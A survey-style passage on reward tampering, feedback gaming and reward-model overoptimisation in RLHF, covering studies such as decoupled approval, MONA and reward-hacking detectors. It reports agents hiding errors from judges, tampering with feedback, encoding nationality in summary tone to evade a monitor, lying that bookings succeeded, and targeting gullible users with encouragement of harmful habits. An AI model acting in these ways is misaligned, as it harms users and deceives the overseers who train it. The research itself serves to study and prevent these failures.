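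The reverse does not hold. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals but not the sides. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

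They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function for every record. In their running example, a child adopts whichever career, banker or doctor, the first parent they ask recommends, and each parent independently recommends either with equal chance. If the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on whom they ask, so the process is influenceable. In the matching uninfluenceable process, the environment fixes the goal. If both parents would say "banker", the reward is $\tfrac32R_{\text{banker}}-\tfrac12R_{\text{doctor}}$. If they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from one parent considers these two cases equally likely, and their average is $R_{\text{banker}}$, the same reward as in the original process.

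The general proof builds such goals one observation at a time. Each observation shifts the average reward function, and unriggability ensures that the shifts following any action average to zero. The proof can therefore attach these shifts to the environments without changing what the agent expects. This construction preserves the agent's optimal behaviour, whether good or bad. The chess agent would still lose its games on purpose, but its odd goal would now count as a fixed fact about the world.

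### Paying to be told, and refusing to ask

Riggable learning can make an agent waste effort under every goal it might have. Suppose asking the leading question lowers the coding agent's reward by 1. Asking it and building the prototype then earns 9, which is still more than 6. But building the same prototype without asking would have earned 1 more, whether the user wanted A or B. The agent asks only because the answer changes which goal it is scored on.

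Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the learning process is unriggable, the agent's best plan never does worse than some alternative under every goal and in every outcome. Suppose it did. For each goal, pick a number between the highest reward from the best plan and the lowest reward from the alternative. Because the process is unriggable, both plans lead to the same average goal, and so to the same average of these numbers. The alternative earns more than that average and the best plan earns less, which contradicts the assumption that it was best.

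By contrast, any riggable process can produce such waste if someone replaces its goals with suitable ones. The proof starts from a point where two actions lead to different average goals. It gives the goal that follows the first action a value of 1 after that action and 2 after the second. It gives the goal that follows the second action a value of −1 after the first action and 0 after the second. The agent therefore takes the first action, which yields 1 rather than 0, even though both goals have higher values after the second.

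In one experiment, simple agents learned on a small grid with money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the correct goal was whichever the mother would say. When the agent knew that she would say "banker", it still went to ask her, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went straight for the money. Without an answer, the learning process gave the two goals equal weight, so the agent counted its reward as 4.9, although its true reward was −0.1. A deployed agent that expects a correction could have the same reason not to ask for it.

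The proposed remedy is to define the agent's goal by what people *would* have said if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This is like telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note contains no evidence about what that person would have written. On the grid, an agent with this goal went straight for the correct item when it knew the mother's answer. When the parents' answers were random and independent, it took the longer walk to the mother and earned 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and calculated its reward as 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45.

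Estimating what people would have said is difficult in practice. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Recalibration from live feedback is such a process.

### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term feedback tampering for an agent's undue influence on how people train or update its reward function. Its causal diagrams have arrows from the agent's actions to the reward function and from there to reward. The agent has no incentive to alter the reward function if no path of arrows runs from an action through that function to the agent's objective. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not have an incentive.

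The test case is a grid where the user wants diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past them. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best behaviour depends on how the agent treats future updates to the reward function.

| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
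|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward function, foreseeing that an update would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring the effect of updates on its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds once corrected |
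| By the user's intended goal, with updates as evidence about it | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The last agent is uninfluenceable, and it plans for the correction without resisting it. Everitt and colleagues show that its only incentive concerning the user's data is to make them more informative, assuming, among other things, that the data don't themselves affect the world or the reward. Even this incentive could be harmful if the agent pressed people for answers. The designer must also specify in advance how reliable different kinds of feedback are. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

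### Preferences that the agent changes

A fixed intended goal may not exist. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts with a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Both requests are sincere. The paper models such cases by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the agent's actions.

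In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him. Bob reports his satisfaction accurately throughout.

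Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this if the system meets him before he has changed, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and note that standard reward modelling comes close to it when developers fit a reward model once and then optimise against that model. Frequent refitting has the opposite weakness, because it adopts users' new preferences even if the agent caused the change.

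Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. All either permit influence that people may not want or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour. The equations can't determine which definition to use, because the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. If the example were about a difficult course that a student comes to value, rather than conspiracy theories, changing the student's preferences might seem right.

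### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who have stable preferences and report them honestly can also misjudge an agent because they miss something. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent installs software and a person judges the result from the log. The agent can discard error messages when it runs commands, so an empty log may mean success or a hidden failure. The person assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure.

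Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. A person who sees an empty log and believes the installation failed with probability $p$ values the log at $10(1-p)$, which is 8 if $p=0.2$. When an installation fails, an agent that shows the error gets a reward of 0, and one that hides it gets 8. A higher $p$ reduces the reward for hiding the error, but it stays above 0 for any $p$ below 1.

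Suspicion also affects honest agents. An agent that succeeds with an empty log earns 8, but it would earn 10 with a longer log that proves the installation worked. It therefore has an incentive to spend up to 2 units of the user's time or money on proof, even if the user would have preferred the quiet installation.

An agent's average score equals its true utility, plus the average amount by which people overrate its work, minus the average amount by which they underrate it. If training prefers one agent to another that has higher true utility, people must overrate the preferred agent's work more, underrate it less, or both. Researchers call overrating it more "deceptive inflation" and underrating it less "overjustification". These are the only two ways in which people's limited view can mislead training, and collecting more judgements from people with the same view would correct neither.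 Later experiments measure how often such behaviour misleads real judges.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) decouples the feedback that trains an agent from the actions the agent takes. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. Training uses only the supervisor's approval of the query.

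Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating that arrives afterwards. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1. With decoupling, the agent may still press the button while the supervisor is rating either action. If it does so 30% of the time, the average rating is 1 + 3 = 4 for working and 0 + 3 = 3 for pressing. Working is still rated 1 higher than pressing, and this would be true however often the agent pressed the button.

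The general proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the query, $\delta(k)$ the supervisor's true approval and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the agent carried out. The expected training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\right]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\right]$$

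The two factors in the last term separate because the agent draws the actions independently. The final factor is zero because the query probabilities must sum to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The distortion therefore disappears from the average update, although it can still add noise.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

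| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
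| Secure rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, so the better decoupled agent showed no sign of extra tampering. The better decoupled agent's return was about 7% below that of the agent with secure rewards, while the Q-learning version's was about 20% below. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The results average only two training runs per method, and the "supervisor" was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the long-term effects of actions the agent never took.

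The proof also requires the distortion to be the same whichever action the supervisor is rating. That is plausible for a button that adds 10 to every score, but much less so for persuasion. If an agent convinces a user that prototypes are best, the user will rate prototypes higher but tested programs the same or lower. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such self-promoting actions break their assumption. They suspect that the method might still help if the agent rarely chose these actions, but they don't prove this.

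### Approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different separation. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so the coding agent's leading question gets credit for the 10 it earns later. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward plus an overseer's approval:

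$$\max_{a_i}\; r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer may think far ahead but must not base the approval on what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It would ask a leading question only if the overseer approved of the question itself.

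The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and its reward depended on how many of those tests the code passed. With the same feedback as MONA, ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests that weak code could pass. The ordinarily trained model had a higher measured reward than the MONA-trained one, but its code did worse on the researchers' hidden tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer because it otherwise had little left to learn, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

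In another task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively and then used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's stated nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the ordinarily trained model to hide the information, since the behaviour was much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

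The ban on outcomes is essential. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the job, and the score of the copy's decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. This limits the use of deployment feedback, because users usually rate an agent after seeing the results of its actions. If developers fit a reward model to such ratings and use it to approve earlier steps, the approval may depend on outcomes again.

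MONA limits performance somewhat by design, because an agent can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which baffled experts before they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for present systems, where they expect monitoring to be enough.

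It also does not prevent a single action, such as a flattering answer, from winning undeserved approval. Decoupled approval partly addresses this. In the apple room, agents trained on approval of their own actions did not seek out chances to tamper, but they tampered when they came across the blocks. Decoupling also reduced this opportunistic tampering.

### Should the agent anticipate updates?

Gauthier and colleagues want the agent to account for how its answers will change the reward model. Farquhar and colleagues, like Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, want to remove any incentive to shape later rewards. Krueger and colleagues consider systems that can improve their results by changing their own future data. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.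 They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" shows that training an agent only on its immediate reward does not always stop it from learning to raise its later rewards. In the paper's test, cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained only on immediate rewards should therefore refuse to cooperate, and simple learners did refuse. The researchers then trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Agents that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra reward when the selection took place, so cooperation often spread. Developers who keep whichever version has the best figures after weeks of use may select for influence over users in the same way.

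Moving the agents between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in this test, because each agent's investment then benefited another. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection had sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers.

The disagreement turns on what the labels report. With full weight and a sensitivity factor of 1, the simplified correction by Gauthier and colleagues subtracts from an answer's score $r$ its excess over the label $L$ that people will give, which leaves

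$$r-(r-L)=L$$

The far-sighted agent therefore aims for the label itself. Consider two answers with these values:

| | Current score | Label that reports true utility | Label from a user whom the answer has persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Persuasive answer | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A short-sighted agent chooses the plain answer, which scores 7, over the persuasive answer, which scores 6. If labels match true utility, a far-sighted agent makes the same choice by a wider margin, 7 to 4. If the persuasive answer can change its own label, the far-sighted agent chooses it instead, 10 to 7, although the user gets 3 less in true utility.

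Gauthier and colleagues tested their method only with labels that the agent could not alter because they came from a fixed formula or a frozen model. Their results support foresight under that condition but provide no evidence about users whom the agent can persuade. Foresight also helped the agent in Everitt's grid that went straight to the user for correction, again because the intended goal was fixed.

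Some feedback on deployed agents nearly meets the condition. A coding agent can't change whether its program passes hidden tests, and it has little influence over independent judges who see the full record and have never talked to it. The case for removing the incentive is stronger for ratings from the agent's own users, since its words may have shaped what they know and want.

Training on immediate rewards stops the agent from planning to influence its judges, but the reward model can still learn from inaccurate ratings that the agent has influenced. If the short-sighted agent happens to give the persuasive answer and the user rates it 10, the next refit will raise that answer's score, and the agent will then choose it without any foresight.

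## Experiments with simulated preference labels

Measuring a reward model's errors requires the true score of every answer an agent gives, and human judgements are too slow and expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and an agent trains on the smaller model's scores. Researchers can then score the agent's answers with both models at any point during training and measure the gap between the scores.

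Unlike a person, a gold model always gives the same answer the same score, and the agent can't tire it, persuade it or change its tastes. These experiments therefore measure how agents exploit errors in a learned scorer, but not feedback gaming. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could differ from what people want, for instance because human labellers choose answers that only appear to match their wishes. The gold model is also a neural network trained on a limited set of human judgements. If it overrates long answers, an agent that learns to write them will seem to have improved.

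### How true scores rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They optimised against these models in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the agent writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the distance from the original agent as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold score followed

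$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the slope of the first formula is zero. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$, for example, it peaks at a distance of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at 20.1. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so developers can't tell from it that they have passed the peak.

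The researchers chose these formulas by trial and error, but they tested the second on new data. They fitted it to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000 well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the first formula to methods that train an agent directly on comparisons. The formula fitted well there too, but a simple quadratic in $d$ had a similar error, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

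Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and so tolerated more optimisation. The size of the agent mattered less. The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for a 6-billion-parameter agent as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the agent closer to its starting point but did not raise the true score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

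Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to two faults. Random errors in the scores make some answers look better than they are. If these errors vary as much as true quality does, each extra point of score brings only half a point of true quality on average, but true quality still rises. The paper attributes the eventual fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Refitting the reward model on the agent's new answers should help with these unfamiliar answers, but not with the random errors.

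The formula also gives a prediction for iterated RLHF. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each refit restores the original $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

In the example above, one round covering a distance of 20.1 gains nothing, while four rounds covering the same total distance gain about 28. The four-round estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every round is as productive as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption and expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

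### How much more data helps

More judgements also delay overoptimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest true score that best-of-*n* selection could reach with *n* up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

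The pattern held with noisy labels. In one version the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. But these errors are independent, so they average out as data accumulates, whereas different human judges often make the same mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how far developers should let an agent move, or its KL budget. In their theoretical model, this budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats (the unit of KL divergence). That figure doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. The experiments support Gao's general picture, but they used the gold model to locate each peak, which developers can't do. They also covered a single round without training an agent,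 so they don't test what happens when the loop repeats.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues did run the loop repeatedly. Their agent was a version of the open language model Pythia with 410 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the agent wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the pairs. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and the agent trained on its scores for 6,000 steps. The team ran four rounds, used eight random seeds for all settings but one, and also tried reward models with 160 million parameters. They varied three choices:

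| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which judgements to fit | The latest round's; all rounds' together; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data |
| Which reward model to use | The latest; the average score of all so far; the lowest score of all so far; one model whose parameters are the average of all so far |
| Where the agent starts | The original supervised model; the latest agent; a blend of the previous round's starting and finishing agents |

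The first round showed ordinary overoptimisation, with the gold score falling below its starting level beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence for every method of combining the judgements, provided the agent restarted from the original model.

Keeping all the judgements worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, this reward model had been trained on 4,000 comparisons and the alternatives on only 1,000. Training on the latest 1,000 gave similar results to training on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, so the advantage seems to come more from the amount of data than from mixing old and new. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If the same holds for Wolf's models, the first round was easy to improve on.

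Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Diminishing returns to data may partly explain this. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern applied here, the third batch of 1,000 comparisons would add a little over half as much as the second, and the fourth about two fifths as much as the second.

Comparing average scores also missed some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of gold and learned scores, because the few highest-scored answers have a large influence on training. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the agent had changed enough, even when the averages stayed close.

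With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging scores nor averaging parameters clearly improved on using only the latest model. One likely reason is that the older models had not been trained on the current agent's answers, so including them in the average brings back some outdated scores. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from keeping all the data. If three models scored an answer 8, 4 and 3, for example, the average would be 5 and the lowest score would be 3. Both methods require every past reward model to score every answer, so each later round takes more computation.

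The agent's starting point made a large difference. Restarting from the original supervised model in every round, as Anthropic had done in 2022, was the most reliable option. Agents that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after they had overoptimised, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Agents that restarted each time, using the same kind of sampled data, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety, because training has few alternatives to reinforce when an agent gives nearly the same answer every time.

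Blending the starting and finishing agents produced steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards the previous round's training and so limits how far the agent can move from the original model.

These experiments do not show that the loop converges. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, so the sensitivity condition in the theory of Perdomo and colleagues generally fails. The loop still improved for four rounds, but that is too few to show where it would settle.

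### Why one simulation improved and another collapsed

Gauthier and colleagues saw alignment collapse in a broadly similar loop, but their main simulation differed from Wolf's in most of the ways that mattered.

| | Wolf's most reliable setting | Gauthier's standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 |
| New judgements per round | 1,000 | 5 |
| Judgements kept | All | The latest 50 |
| Reward model | Language model with 70 or 160 million parameters | Small network with two layers of 32 units |
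| Reward model at each refit | Starts afresh | Continues from the last refit |
| Agent at each round | Restarts from the original model | Continues from the last round |

The two teams also measured success differently. Wolf and colleagues compared each round with the first, whereas Gauthier and colleagues knew the best achievable utility and measured how far the agent fell short of it. Wolf and colleagues' measure can therefore show improvement even when the agent remains far from the best achievable utility.

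Data retention explains part of the difference. Gauthier's loop did well with its full history but not reliably with only the latest 500 judgements. At five judgements a round, those cover the last 100 rounds, and the agent may have given much the same answers throughout them. Wolf's loop improved even when it kept only the latest round's data, but each round supplied 1,000 new comparisons and the agent restarted every time.

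Reward-model capacity mattered in both studies. Enlarging Gauthier's reward model largely removed the collapse, and Wolf's larger reward models helped most when the agent or the reward function carried something over from earlier rounds. The reward model in Gauthier's language-model test also had limited capacity, because training could change only its final layer.

Resets are the hardest factor to judge, since Gauthier and colleagues did not try them. Wolf's runs without resets resembled collapse, which suggests that resetting the agent prevented it in the others. However, Gauthier's agent did well without resets when the reward model was large enough or kept all its data. Resets therefore seem most valuable when the reward model is weak, because they stop the agent from carrying one round's mistakes into the next.

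### Correcting for stale data without new labels

Fresh judgements are expensive, so some researchers try to get more from old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current agent would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the agent that wrote the answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one, a comparison between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ receives the weight

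$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

With importance weighting, a comparison counts 1.5 times if the current agent is three times as likely as the agent that produced the answers to give the preferred one, and half as likely to give the rejected one. This helps when a reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere, because it concentrates the model's accuracy on the answers that the agent now gives. With unlimited data, the weighted refit would become as accurate on those answers as the reward model's design allows, but an unweighted refit might not.

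The researchers tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The figures below are the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer from the dataset.

| Task and agent | Standard training | One corrected refit | Two corrected refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
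| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. They also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. In that test, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after two corrected refits. Only the first row of the table is an average over several runs.

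The weights probably don't explain most of the improvement, though. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest agent instead of the original one. In a separate single-seed experiment, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The weights were also almost equal. Very uneven weights make a refit unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, after which a comparison that had become a million times likelier would count only about 1.4% more. The experiment didn't test refitting the reward model without weights, so some of the remaining gain may come from refitting alone.

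Unlike many of Wolf's agents, these still improved when they continued from one stage to the next, so continuing is not always harmful. But reweighting can't supply judgements that nobody made, such as those of a trick that appears in none of the old answers.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels, by adapting a reward model trained on old preferences to the agent's latest answers during training. Agents trained this way learned faster and scored better on a separate test set than those with a fixed reward model. The method has the same limit, because unlabelled answers show what the agent now does but not whether people like them.

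### Detecting reward hacking inside the reward model

Developers who can't see the true score need another sign that overoptimisation has begun. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for one in the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an answer before scoring it. They train the reward model to keep information that predicts preferences and discard the rest, so that features such as length have less influence. The representations of answers from the original supervised model then form a cluster. Ordinary answers from the trained agent stay near this cluster, while reward-hacked ones tend to lie far outside it. The researchers report this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets.

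To measure how far outside, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the cluster spreads in each direction. If $h$ is an answer's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the cluster's mean and covariance, the squared distance is

$$D^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

If the cluster has a normal distribution, the distance determines the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least this far out. The method flags an answer when that probability is below a threshold such as 1%. With only two dimensions, the 1% threshold would be a $D^2$ of about 9.2, or roughly three standard deviations from the centre. The share of flagged answers measures how severe the hacking is. The method would flag about 1 in 100 ordinary answers by mistake, so 100 flags among 10,000 answers would not be evidence of hacking, but 1,000 would be a reason to stop training and investigate.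 Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training, in place of the usual KL penalty. This lets the agent change its wording freely as long as its answers stay near the cluster.

The test detects unusual answers, which are not necessarily bad. An agent that learned something useful and new might also move away from the cluster, while a trick that the original model already used would remain inside it. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4, to label answers as reward-hacked, so the reported pattern depends on those labels. In a recalibration loop, developers could use the flags to choose which answers to send to human judges, whose verdicts would show whether the reward model had scored them wrongly.

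## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers studying feedback gaming must replace the gold reward model with a judge the agent can sway. They usually have a second language model play the user, because training an agent on real people until it learns to manipulate them would be slow, costly and often unethical.

### Learning to please users who reward harm

These experiments began with *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paid annotators' judgements. In each of the four settings, a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

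| Setting | Why a harmful reply earns a good rating | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a problem such as drinking or gambling talks to a therapy chatbot | The user wants someone to approve of the habit | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error | The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it | Claim that the booking succeeded, avoid the subject or suggest not going |
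| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | In the simulation, users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the agent higher afterwards | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their own view | The user likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 5 gave a reward of 8. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the agent towards the thumbs-up replies and away from the thumbs-down ones using Kahneman–Tversky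 Optimization (KTO), which works without pairs of answers or a separate reward model.

The original model behaved well in nearly all these settings, but within a few rounds of training it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered taking medicines from work and selling them to pay for tickets. The trained agent praised the plan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

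A reward model fitted to these ratings would have learned to prefer the same harmful replies.

### Targeting 2% of users

Most people who ask a therapist for help probably don't want encouragement to keep drinking, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward such encouragement, and others, who reward sound advice. The agent could see a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

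A small minority of gameable users is enough for targeted encouragement to raise an agent's average rating. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 4 points and lowers everyone else's by 4. An agent that encourages everyone changes its average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84. An agent that encourages only gameable users raises its average by 0.08. The gain is tiny, but no drop in other users' ratings offsets it. Developers who watched the average would see a slight improvement, and if they read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a gameable user.

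In further experiments where half the users were gameable, the agent learned to target them even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. When the only clue was a favourite colour, it learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. When there was no clue at the start, it had to identify gameable users from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so this behaviour can also harm people who would never reward it.

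### Safety data and filters that backfired

Williams and colleagues first added standard safety data to every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the agents' results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the problem was gone. The tests also missed targeted behaviour when no safety data was added. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained agent scored about the same as the original model.

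They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter: a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behavior.

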